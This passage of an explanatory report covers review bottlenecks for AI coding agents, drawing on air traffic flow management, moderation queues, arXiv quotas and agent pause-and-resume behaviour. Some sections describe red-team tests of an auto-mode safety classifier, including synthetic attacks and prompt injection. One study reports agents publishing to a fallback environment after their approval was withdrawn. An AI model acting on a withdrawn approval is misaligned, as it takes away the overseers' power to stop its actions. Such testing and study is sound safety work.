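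The gain is modest, and the method learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, each with a known right answer. A review group that plants errors gets perhaps two results per reviewer a week, so for now a simple list of who knows which part of the code may be the best guide. Assigning a batch also requires knowing what is in it. Launch holds help because the scheduler can see the waiting tasks before any agent starts and reserve Ana's time for the ones where her review matters most.

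A reviewer who gets all the hardest cases will appear to make more mistakes. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare reviewers fairly and the software can keep its estimates current. This would also help reviewers learn, since someone who never sees billing code won't get better at reviewing it.

### Whether a person should see an item at all

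So far, each item still gets a human review. On a large social network that is impossible. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts for each reviewer. In their model, software immediately decides whether a post stays up, then decides whether a person should check that decision. It sends the post to a person if

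β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period if the software's decision stands, and ℓ is the number of periods in which people will view the post. Their product is the loss that a review could avoid. Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and it estimates the harm one more post does by adding to the congestion. The constant β puts this loss and Q on the same scale. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(K × ℓₘₐₓ), where K is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ is the longest time that any post is viewed.

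With four types of post and a longest viewing time of 100 periods, β is 0.05. A post's avoidable loss must then be at least 20 times the number of posts of its type in the queue.

| Posts of the same type waiting | Smallest avoidable loss that justifies a review |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 |

When no posts are waiting, every post goes to a person. A post with an avoidable loss of 90 goes to a person if four posts are waiting, but not if five are.

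The avoidable loss can be higher for posts that are clearly worth allowing on average than for borderline ones. Suppose half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm and the other half do 1 unit of good. The software has no basis for choosing whether to allow them, but either choice has an expected loss of only 0.5 per post. In another type, 10% do 20 units of harm and the rest do 10 units of good. Allowing them all is clearly right on average, but the expected loss is 2 per post, four times as much. Many agent actions resemble the second type, such as a cleanup command that is nearly always useful but occasionally deletes something important.

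Lykouris and Weng prove that simpler rules can do badly. In their example, one post arrives in each period and reviewers need an average of two periods to check one. An ideal system would review half the posts immediately and incur half of the avoidable loss. Leaving every post to the software incurs all of that loss. Sending every post to reviewers incurs at least two-thirds of it, because the queue grows until most posts have stopped circulating before anyone reviews them. A fixed risk threshold is no safer, since all the posts that arrive may fall just below it.

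The rule needs some adjustment for agents because a code change normally has no effect until someone approves it, so waiting only delays the work. A post that is waiting for review is already online or removed, so a wrong decision does harm in the meantime. An organisation could still compare avoidable loss with queue length, but it would have to choose its own β.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, published in October, calculate the best threshold for each queue length instead of using an approximation. A language model answers questions, and the system either passes the answer on or sends the question to an expert. It should choose the expert if

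(1 − h) × cost of a wrong answer > M

where h is the probability that the model's answer is right. M is the cost of the expert's review plus all the future waiting that one more question in the queue will cause.

Their main experiments assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 per round to each waiting question. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. For the last question in a run, their formulas imply that an expert should review any answer less than 69% likely to be right if the queue is empty. The threshold falls to 35% with four questions waiting and 9% with seven. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would therefore be reviewed if the queue were empty but go straight to the user if four questions were waiting. The thresholds are higher when experts work faster. If experts clear every question before the next one arrives, no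 queue forms, so tracking its length has no benefit.

Saketos and colleagues also assume that the system doesn't know h at the start and can learn whether an answer was right only when an expert checks it. If the first few checks go well by chance, the system may stop asking for them, and then nothing will correct its estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by using a cautiously low estimate of h until it has enough evidence. Lykouris and Weng describe a similar problem in which 95% of videos are harmful, but the queue of text posts is always longer, so reviewers never reach a video and the software leaves every video online. To prevent this, they reserve one place in the queue for an item whose review the software can learn from.

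A model's apparent confidence is a poor substitute for this evidence. Saketos and colleagues had two small language models answer each medical exam question 20 times and measured how often the answers agreed. When all 20 agreed, one model was right 79% of the time and the other 68%. Methods that treated agreement as a reliable measure of accuracy incurred 20 to 65 times as much unnecessary cost as the best learning method.

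Both models assume that the human is always right. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, a review avoids half as much loss. Reviewing the post with an avoidable loss of 90 would then avoid a loss of 45, and the post should go to a person only if no more than two others are waiting. Since reviewers probably catch fewer errors as the queue grows, the threshold should rise faster than it does in either model.

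### Automated checks as extra capacity

An automated check can handle far more requests than any reviewer, so it is an attractive option for handling overflow. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers of its coding agent, describes a prototype that an engineer built at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions, and anything sensitive went to a person. At that ratio, a reviewer who can answer 20 requests an hour could cover agents that produce 200 requests an hour.

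An automated check saves less review time when items differ in length and it handles only the short ones. Suppose 80% of code changes take 5 minutes to review and the rest take 40, for an average of 12. If an automated check handles all the short ones, it removes 80% of the items but only a third of the work. The reviewer's capacity also falls from five changes an hour to one and a half, because only the long ones are left. A group that adds an automated check therefore has to recalculate its declared capacity.

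The check must also be good enough to replace a person. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how much harm each action did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, defined as damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

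These sessions were not a random sample. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work. The percentages also don't account for how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If auto mode sessions were flagged 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm across all sessions. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that switching modes prevented the harm.

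Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

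A third test covered prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to take over the agent. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, even without the extra safeguards, the latest Claude models gave way to only 0.09% of the attacks, a rate at which fewer than one success would be expected in 720 attempts. The result therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance and provides almost no evidence of what auto mode adds.

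Overall, the evidence supports letting an automated check handle routine approvals, which also saves time. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

The main reason to keep people reviewing high-stakes changes is the size of the possible damage. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, the automated check misses a tenth of those, and a careful reviewer would catch half of what it missed. Human review is then worth 5 cents per action if a dangerous action does $1,000 of damage, and $50 if it does $1 million, which is enough to pay for a fair amount of an engineer's time.

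That figure depends heavily on the reviewer. The paid testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At that rate, the review would be worth about $5. A person who gets two important requests a day, with time to investigate, should do better than someone reviewing their fiftieth prompt, but nobody seems to have measured how much better. Adding a person to a high-stakes decision is useful only if that person doesn't have to review most other decisions.

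Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems their customers depend on. Anthropic chose the customers Vorwerck interviewed for a promotional article, so they are not typical, but even these enthusiastic users keep some decisions for themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. The engineer at Nuro returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people.

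### How a local fix moves the overload

Each of these measures can relieve one group by overloading another. Airlines sometimes do this by accident when a dispatcher, to avoid a restriction, files a flight plan that dips below the crowded sector and climbs again afterwards. Eurocontrol (2022) warned that such plans were unlikely to avoid the delay and more likely to overload the lower sector or lead to a new restriction there, which would apply to the same flight. Something similar happens when a team divides one risky code change into five small ones so that each qualifies for a lighter check.

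Flow managers' restrictions can also interfere with one another, which Hoang and colleagues call regulation cascading. A flight usually crosses several sectors, so delaying it to protect one changes when it reaches the later ones. If managers in Munich, Vienna and Zurich each restrict traffic to protect their own sectors during a storm, the restrictions from each city make the forecasts used in the other two wrong.

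Hoang and colleagues simulated seven busy days of European traffic from the summer of 2023, with more than 22,000 flights a day. A simple policy capped each overloaded sector at its declared capacity, starting with the worst. It increased the total overload on all seven days, because the delayed flights crowded other sectors later.

Hoang and colleagues also compared two more careful planners on four of the days, with each planner imposing 40 restrictions. One always chose the restriction that helped most at that moment. The other planned several steps ahead and accounted for how the restrictions would combine. The first planner removed between 37% and 54% less overload than the second. Hoang and colleagues conclude that cascading can reduce a plan's effectiveness by up to half. This is an indirect estimate from a simulation, and the planner that worked several steps ahead also imposed more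 delay, but the difference was large on all four days.

Two review teams can have the same problem. Suppose a billing team and a security team can each review four changes an hour. Between 10:00 and 11:00, six changes are due at billing and three at security. The head of billing sees that security has room and sends two changes over. But the security reviewers don't know the billing code and need twice as long to review each change, so the two take as much time as four of their own.

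| Plan | Billing, 10:00–11:00 | Security, 10:00–11:00 | Billing, 11:00–12:00 | Security, 11:00–12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Send two changes to security | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Hold two changes for an hour | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The table gives each team's load, measured in changes of normal length. Doing nothing leaves billing two changes over its limit. Sending those two to security leaves security three over, which increases the total overload. Holding them until 11:00 solves the problem, but only someone who can see both teams' schedules for the next two hours would know that. If the head of security reacts by delaying security's own changes, any that also need a billing review will reach billing late, and the 11:00 forecast will be wrong.

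Automated checks can suddenly overload reviewers. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. If a new rule blocks a common command and 30 agents run into it within 15 minutes, a reviewer who can handle 20 requests an hour could face dozens at once.

European planners simulate a reroute before making it, and a company can easily do the same before changing a routing rule. It can apply the new rule to last week's work and count the minutes of review that each team would have received. It should also make one change at a time and update the forecast before making the next, which is how Hoang and colleagues' planner keeps its traffic forecast accurate.

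They also found that choosing the right group of flights matters more than choosing the right place to restrict them. When their planner examined only 5 crowded places at each step instead of 20, its results stayed within 5% to 10% of the full search, because many of the places led it to the same flights. A company could likewise look for a source of work that burdens several teams. If an agent updates software libraries every night and each update needs both a billing and a security review, spreading those updates over the week would relieve both teams.

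## When the number of agent tasks has no natural limit

Flow management works because air traffic has quiet hours that can absorb the excess from busy ones. In the example near Zurich, the 12 excess flights fit into the next hour if only 28 others are due then, and the delay doesn't spread further. Even after a bad day, the backlog usually clears at night, when traffic thins out. Airlines can't fill the quiet hours with extra flights at short notice, because each flight needs an aircraft, a crew and enough passengers to pay for it.

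Agent tasks need none of these. A person can request ten tasks almost as easily as one, and agents can start further tasks themselves. If a reviewer has 28 slots a day and gets 30 requests, the line grows by two tasks a day. After 70 working days it contains 140 tasks, and a new task waits five working days. A launch hold would stop those tasks from going stale, but it can't shorten the line.

Retries add to the load without anyone requesting more work. If the reviewer rejects 30% of results and the agent tries again each time, each request needs an average of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, reviews. Twenty new requests a day then require about 28.6 reviews, which is more than the 28 slots can hold.

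### Agent output and review in practice

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a dataset on public GitHub repositories, has the most direct figures on review. It includes 230 agent pull requests merged into shared code between 7 May and 5 June 2026, in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (user bookmarks). For 44.3% of these pull requests, GitHub showed no human reviewer other than the author.

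| Agent | Reviewed by another person | Median time to merge | Share of pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours | 66.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes | 80.5% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes | 61.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes | 87.1% |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours | 43.3% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes | 91.5% |

The sample is small, so the 44.3% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The differences between agents are much less certain because the sample has an average of only 38 pull requests per agent. The overall share also depends on how many pull requests the sample included from each agent.

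Developers may have read some of the 44.3% of changes that had no recorded reviewer. If a developer read every line an agent wrote, opened the pull request under their own name and merged it, Amplifying would count no reviewer. A recorded review may also have been only a single click. The data exclude private repositories, where company rules often require a second person to review changes.

The short merge times also don't mean that queues are short. The medians cover only merged changes, so they leave out changes that are still waiting, and a change that its author merges after 11 minutes probably never joined a queue. It would be more useful to know how many finished agent changes are waiting inside companies, and for how long, but nobody seems to publish those figures.

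Companies do publish pull request counts, usually to advertise something. AAIF, an industry body linked to the Linux Foundation, gives two examples in a post promoting its conference. A Place for Mom, which helps families find care for older relatives, built a software platform with agents and opened 3,478 pull requests in ten months, about 16 per working day. At 12 minutes each, one person could review those in a little over three hours a day. Datadog, a software monitoring company, handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, though that count doesn't separate agents' work from people's. At the same rate, reviewing them would take 2,000 hours a week, or about 70 full-time reviewers if each spent 70% of their time on it.

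Outside software, the best record is from arXiv, a free archive where researchers post papers after volunteer moderators have screened them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives monthly submissions of 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew about 10% a year for eight years, then about 40% a year for the last two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. These are complete counts, but they don't separate papers written with AI from the rest. Naito cites a more abrupt rise at the Japan Patent Office, where applications reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the month before. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

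### Compound growth against linear capacity

Naito's main argument is that hiring can't keep up with growth of this kind. Suppose the review load starts at W₀ hours a year and grows by a fraction g annually, so that after t years it is W₀(1 + g)ᵗ. Capacity starts at C₀ and grows by the same amount each year, a fraction a of its starting level, so it is C₀(1 + at). The initial slack, s, is C₀/W₀. The load catches up with capacity when

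t = [ln(s) + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g)

This always happens if g is above zero, because (1 + g)ᵗ eventually outgrows any straight line. The slack and the hiring rate enter only through logarithms, so large increases in either postpone the date only a little, whereas the growth rate divides the whole expression.

If reviewers use half their capacity today and the load grows by 30% a year, it will exceed their capacity in 2.6 years without hiring. Adding a tenth of the original staff every year extends the time to 3.9 years. The table compares other changes, all without yearly hiring.

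| Change made today | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| Double the capacity | 5.3 |
| Cut the load by 95% for good | 14.1 |
| Slow its growth from 30% to 15% a year | 5.0 |
| Slow its growth to 5% a year | 14.2 |
| Stop its growth | Never |

Doubling the number of reviewers gains 2.6 years, about as much as halving the growth rate. Slowing growth to 5% gains as much as eliminating 95% of the work.

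Naito's cap on review hours protects reviewers but can't limit the backlog by itself. If the cap is 100 hours a week and 110 hours of work are admitted each week, the backlog grows by 10 hours a week. After a year it is 520 hours, and a new submission waits more than five weeks. Naito proves that the backlog stays bounded only if the work admitted over any period exceeds the cap by no more than a fixed amount. If demand grows 30% a year, an institution exactly at its review capacity today could admit only 27% of submissions in five years and 7% in ten.

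The conclusion depends on capacity growing more slowly than load. Naito acknowledges that load would never overtake capacity if capacity compounded at the same rate or faster, but expects AI assistance to multiply a reviewer's output by only a limited factor. That expectation is questionable for code, because the models that write more of it each year also get better at checking it. Naito replies that an accountable person would still have to verify an AI checker's verdicts, and excludes work that a mechanical check can settle. Tests settle some questions about a code change but rarely whether it was a good idea, so the argument covers part of the review load in software. No load can grow by 30% a year forever, but a few years of such growth would be enough to cause serious trouble.

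### Competition for shared reviewers

Naito also assumes open submission, but a company that owns all its agents can refuse to launch them. Naito excludes a similar case, in which a fixed medical staff uses AI for diagnosis, because the institution controls the caseload and better supervision may keep up with it. A software project that accepts pull requests from strangers is still open in Naito's sense, and so is a company whose agents start work whenever a customer files a complaint.

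In a company that controls its own launches, the danger is that teams compete for shared reviewers. The team that launches a task gets all the benefit but bears only part of the delay. The waiting-time formula shows how large the other part is. Multiplying the average wait, W, by the arrival rate gives the total waiting caused in an hour. The amount by which this total rises with one more arrival, minus the new task's own wait, is the delay it imposes on other tasks:

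W/(1 − ρ)

For a reviewer who needs 12 minutes per item and is 80% busy, with c² = 1, W is 48 minutes. An extra task therefore waits 48 minutes and adds four hours of waiting to other tasks, most of which belong to other teams. A team leader who sees only the 48 minutes will launch too many tasks, even without meaning to be selfish. Someone with authority over all the teams has to limit the total number of tasks, as a flow manager limits flights across airlines.

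### Quotas, prices, lotteries and personal time

The simplest limit is a quota. If four teams share 28 review slots a day, each might get seven. This keeps the total within 28, but one team's slots may go unused while another team waits, so teams need a way to lend them. In Naito's simulations, limiting submissions without taking resources away from reviewing never did worse than hiring and better tools alone. Where volume grew by 50% to 100% a year, the limit postponed overload in about 80% of runs. The growth rates are assumptions, so these results mainly show that the limit is safe to add.

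The quota has to belong to a person or a team. Under tianpan.co's scheme, each agent has its own budget of review hours, so anyone who uses up one agent's budget can get more hours by starting another agent.

A company could instead charge for each review. A sensible charge equals the cost of the delay that the task imposes on other tasks. The table assumes the same reviewer and a cost of $30 for each hour a task is delayed.

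| Utilisation | The task's own average wait | Waiting it adds to other tasks | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes | $12 |
| 0.80 | 48 minutes | 4 hours | $120 |
| 0.90 | 108 minutes | 18 hours | $540 |

The charge is small when reviewers have time and rises steeply when they don't, which encourages teams to move work to quiet periods. But nobody knows beforehand how much demand a given charge will remove, so a charge can't guarantee a short queue as a quota can. Naito objects that in public institutions, a fee high enough to restrain a rich applicant would shut out many others. Inside a company, the charge would favour the team with the largest budget, which may not have the most important work. Giving every team the same number of points to spend would avoid this, but it would make the scheme close to a quota with trading.

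Naito mentions lotteries as a fallback. If 40 requests compete for 28 slots, each has a 70% chance. A lottery takes no reviewer time and doesn't favour whoever asks first, but it doesn't prioritise important work. It limits the backlog only if losing requests are dropped. If they all enter again the next day, the lottery becomes a queue in random order. Teams can also improve their odds by entering more often, so the lottery needs a quota on entries.

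Naito's most detailed remedy is personal waiting time. To exceed the normal allowance, a person would wait at an office for perhaps two hours, or longer for a more burdensome submission, and then receive a passcode for one submission. The office would check their identity at the start and end of the wait. Someone who used AI to generate 100,000 drafts at almost no cost would still have to wait 100,000 times to submit them.

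The wait discourages only low-value submissions. In Naito's example, a submission is worth 10,000 to someone whose time costs 30 an hour, and its burden is twice the normal limit. The basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter that person. Waiting is also hardest for people with disabilities and those who live far from an office. Naito offers the scheme only as proof that a mechanism with the right properties can exist, and doesn't recommend adopting it as it stands.

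A company could ask requesters to spend, say, 12 minutes reviewing a colleague's change for each extra slot, rather than making them wait. Review capacity would then rise with demand, provided that the requesters know the code well enough to review it properly.

### The arXiv submission limit

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting every submitter to two submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. Until recently, the time it took to write a paper limited how many most people submitted, and moderators restricted the few who submitted far more.

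The Chinese technology journalist 闻乐 (2026) reports that rejected submissions still count toward the monthly quota because they take up moderators' time. The same rule would make sense for agents, since a rejected code change takes the reviewer as much time as an accepted one, and often more.

In October, arXiv nevertheless received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September. The limit may still have slowed the growth, and one month is too short to judge. But the total shows the weakness of a quota per person when anyone may join. About 21,000 people sending two papers each could produce it, and the quota doesn't affect anyone who sends only one.

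The limit also applies to the person who submits the paper, not to all its authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit. A company can enforce a limit more easily because it knows how many teams it has. If each of four teams gets seven slots, the total is capped at 28, as long as nobody can create a fifth team to get more.

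SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, restricted submissions by subject instead. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away papers about AI models to ease the pressure on moderators and allow time to write a policy, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). It accepted some social research on AI case by case. A company could similarly pause routine updates by agents until a backlog clears. A pause is quick to announce, but it stops useful updates too, and deciding on exceptions takes reviewers' time.

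### The American flight reductions of November 2025

Aviation also limits the number of flights when delaying them isn't enough. At some crowded airports, an airline needs a slot, the right to land or take off at a certain time, and can normally keep it for the next season only by using it. In November 2025, the US government ordered airlines to cancel flights because there were too few controllers for the published timetable.

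Controllers had been working without pay since 3 October because Congress had not approved funding. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) cites safety reports, growing delays and fatigue from unpredictable staff shortages. It required airlines to cut their scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at 40 busy airports. The cut was to start at 4% on 7 November and rise to 6% on 11 November, 8% on 13 November and 10% on 14 November.

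Airlines chose which flights to cancel, but they had to spread the cuts through the day. They could cancel no more than 15% of the flights under any single operating certificate (the licence under which an airline flies), which protected regional routes. Large airlines faced fines of up to $75,000 for each flight above the limit.

The last two steps never took effect. The FAA's *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) kept the cut at 6% from 13 November and let the agency change the percentage without a new order. The agency used that power two days later to lower the cut to 3%. The FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) ended the cut on 17 November, on the grounds that staffing had recovered.

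The FAA (2025) reported that staffing triggers, which are alerts that a control facility is short of controllers, fell from a record 81 on 8 November to one on 16 November. This drop can't be evidence that cancelling flights worked, because controllers' unpaid work ended on 12 November and they were returning to their posts. The cancellations were meant to keep traffic within the capacity of the controllers still at work, and the official record doesn't measure how much they reduced the strain.

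The FAA's *Addendum to November 12, 2025, Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order* (2025) states that the agency had identified airlines whose cuts were too small. Since some airlines fell short even though they faced heavy fines, a company should enforce its limit in the software that starts the agents rather than rely on an email asking teams to launch fewer.

A review group that suddenly loses staff could copy much of this plan. It could cut every team's allowance by the same percentage, let each team decide which tasks to drop, and restore the allowance in steps as reviewers return. But the percentage must apply to a fixed allowance. The FAA could cut 10% from the timetable because airlines had already scheduled those flights. If a company cut 10% from whatever each team requested, a team that wanted 40 reviews could get them by asking for 45.

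### Spare slots and split tasks

Teams will also reserve more slots than they need, to protect themselves. Suppose each of the four teams reserves all seven of its slots but uses only five. The timetable looks full, so the scheduler turns other requests away, while the reviewer is idle for eight slots a day. A good remedy is to count an unused slot as used unless the team returns it early enough for another task to fill it.

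Permanently taking away slots that teams don't use would be a mistake, because teams would launch pointless tasks to protect next month's allowance. The FAA avoided a similar problem in 2025 by treating slots for cancelled flights as used, so airlines had no reason to fly just to keep their slots.

A limit on the number of items encourages people to put more into each one. Naito warns that total review time can then rise while the number of submissions stays constant. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims (the numbered statements of what a patent protects), applicants wrote fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Quick approval for small items instead encourages people to split large ones.

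Splitting work can cause trouble even when nobody is trying to evade a rule. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a Google team that tried to split an enormous pull request. The first part couldn't merge without the second, which needed the third, and the third was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week, the main version of the code was broken. The team now lets distant reviewers approve a change on condition that it passes tests, which avoids 12-hour delays. This is one engineer's account on a vendor's website, but the problem would arise wherever related changes wait in separate queues.

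As with approval requests, counting review minutes instead of items removes most of the reward for both tactics. A 60-minute change and five 12-minute changes would use the same amount of a team's allowance. But someone has to estimate the minutes before the work exists, or correct the team's balance after the review.

### Cancelling instead of waiting

Agent tasks are easier to cancel than flights. Cancelling a flight strands passengers and can leave the aircraft and crew in the wrong city. The FAA at first told airlines to plan their cuts seven days ahead, and later four days ahead. A company can delete an unstarted agent task in a second and lose only the value of its result. It can therefore clear a backlog by deleting tasks, even when an airline with a similar backlog would have to operate the flights.

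The simplest way to stop the line from growing is to let requests expire, but the time limit matters. The reviewer with 28 slots and 30 requests a day, handled in order, falls behind by two requests each day. If requests expire after ten working days, the line grows until it holds about 300 and each task waits almost ten days. Two requests a day then expire, and the line stops growing. If requests expire after one day, the line holds about 30 and nobody waits longer than a day. The reviewer completes 28 a day in both cases, so the longer limit only makes people wait longer.

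Dropping the two least valuable requests each day would be even better than dropping the two oldest. The teams can choose these themselves if each has a quota, because an unimportant task then takes a slot from one of their own important ones. But if a task is easy to cancel, it is also easy to request again, so a request that expires on Monday and returns on Tuesday should count against the team's quota both times. Otherwise, people will program their agents to keep resubmitting requests.

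## Tasks that cannot safely stop and wait

Deleting a request has little downside only until the agent starts work. After that, pacing approval requests works only if the agent can stop partway through a task and wait for an answer without doing harm. Some tasks can't be paused safely, and for those any queue for review does damage.

Aircraft can't stop either, so flow managers prefer to delay them on the ground, but aviation also prepares for waits in the air. For flights under instrument rules, eCFR's *Fuel requirements for flight in IFR conditions* requires enough fuel to reach the destination, continue to an alternate airport, and fly another 45 minutes. Pilots may omit the alternate fuel if the forecast is good enough. Waiting pilots fly a standard pattern in protected airspace, normally with right-hand turns and, according to CFI Notebook's *Aircraft Holding Procedures*, one-minute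 inbound legs at or below 14,000 feet. Under FAA rules, controllers give them the best available estimate of the delay. A pilot therefore knows how long the aircraft can wait and where to go if the wait lasts too long. An agent task has no such reserve or alternate unless someone has designed one.

### Where a task can pause

A pause point is a step where an agent task can stop and wait without harm. Some tasks can pause anywhere, some only at known points, and some not at all once they have started.

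| Task | Where it can wait | What a wait does at other moments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a document | Anywhere | Little, though some facts may go out of date |
| Releasing code to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone | Between stages, if the current stage is working | Leaves some servers on the old version and some on the new |
| Changing the structure of a live database table | Before the change begins or after it ends | May block other programs or leave the data inconsistent |
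| Negotiating live with a supplier | Before the talks open, or in an agreed break | An offer lapses or the supplier leaves |

Whether a job can pause often depends more on the tool than on the task. GitHub's *gh-ost* (2016) describes a built-in way of changing a table in MySQL, a common database, that cannot pause. Killing it halfway causes a long rollback or corrupts the database's own records. GitHub's replacement tool, also called gh-ost, creates an empty table with the new structure, gradually copies the data into it, keeps it up to date as the original changes, and then swaps the two tables. An operator can suspend the copying completely and can postpone the swap until people are available. Changing the tool therefore moves the same job from "cannot pause" to "known pause points", so it is worth looking for a better tool before reserving anyone's time.

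Pausing a task can be unsafe even when its state is saved. The database PostgreSQL can prepare a change, store it on disk and apply it later. PostgreSQL's *PREPARE TRANSACTION* warns against leaving a change in this state for long, because the prepared change keeps its locks, which can block other programs. An agent that prepared a change this way and then asked for approval could hold up other work until the reviewer responded.

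### What changes during a wait

The most obvious risk is that the data changes while the task waits. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how fast correct approvals go out of date in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a sensor network that changes its radio settings. When they rechecked the same proposed actions under the conditions eight simulator steps later, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the correct approvals had become wrong, depending on the system. Eight steps take two seconds in a system that adjusts itself four times a second, so these figures can't predict how many approvals would become wrong while a person is in a meeting.

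Their remedy gives each approval its own time limit, up to a fixed maximum:

time limit in steps = distance from the safety threshold / recent change per step

If a network may lose at most 10% of its messages, is losing 6%, and its loss rate has recently been changing by one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. With time limits set this way, only 0 to 1.8% of approvals expired before use. Part of that improvement may come from blocking more actions, although in the sensor network the system performed as well as before.

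Answering faster doesn't always help. In two of the five systems, the verdict on nearly half of all proposed actions had changed after a single step, and the share was little different after eight. Software should therefore recheck the conditions that determine whether an action is safe immediately before it acts. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent is about to promote to live use. A routine audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. Checking only the version number would send both cases back to the reviewer.

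The person who gave an approval can also withdraw it, even when the data hasn't changed. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) had agents fix bugs and publish the result, but withdrew the approval before they published. A service that checked only whether the code had changed accepted all twelve changes from three leading models, while one that also checked the approval at the moment of writing accepted none. In eleven of twelve such runs where the agent got no notice of the withdrawal, it then published to a test environment, a fallback named in its instructions.

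Other things, such as logins, expire more predictably. If an agent's login lasts an hour and the reviewer answers after 70 minutes, the agent has permission to continue but no access. It needs to renew the login before it resumes, and ideally before it starts any work it can't interrupt.

### Whether agents resume correctly

Most frameworks for building agents handle approvals by saving the run and pausing it. LangGraph, a widely used one, saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely. When the reviewer responds, it runs the interrupted step again from the beginning, according to its developer, LangChain. If that step sends an email before asking for approval, the recipient gets the email twice. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat, and to recheck prices, stock levels and policies after a long wait.

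In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five frameworks behave after pauses and crashes, and no two behaved alike. When CrewAI restored a run after a crash, it repeated a completed step, although its documentation said it wouldn't. CrewAI's own records looked correct afterwards, so if the step had charged a customer's card, only the card statement would have shown the second charge.

LangGraph had different faults. Khan resumed a run from a saved approval point with "yes", then from the same point with "no", and got the result of "yes" both times. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, LangGraph nearly always carried out the approved action once for each process. Two processes on separate machines duplicated it in all ten trials. Two managers who click "approve" at the same moment could therefore pay an invoice twice. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval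 in a shared record before it acts, so only one carries out the action.

These tests used versions from July 2026 and deliberately created the conditions for failure, so they don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use. Even so, a company should test pausing and resuming with its own software before relying on them for payments or deletions.

The model also has to resume the task correctly. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models about 60% of the way through each of 165 web tasks. When the interruption added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 completed 23%. The comparison runs never received the new requirement, so the results don't separate the harm done by interrupting from the difficulty of the tasks. Newer models probably do better. The agents also received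 the new instructions immediately, and nobody seems to have measured how well agents resume after waiting several hours while conditions change.

### A database migration with three approvals

Suppose an agent has to move a company's billing data into a table with a new structure. It starts at 9:00 and needs half an hour to prepare. It then asks for approval to copy the data, which should take two hours. Next it asks for approval to switch to the new table. It turns billing off, swaps the tables and runs checks, which takes ten minutes. Finally it asks for approval to reopen billing.

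In an invented example, each approval takes a reviewer ten minutes. Other reviews, which also average ten minutes with c² = 1, fill 80% of the reviewer's time, so a request in the ordinary queue waits 40 minutes on average.

The agent can wait safely before copying. It can also wait before switching, because the tool keeps the new table up to date. But while it waits for approval to reopen, customers can't pay.

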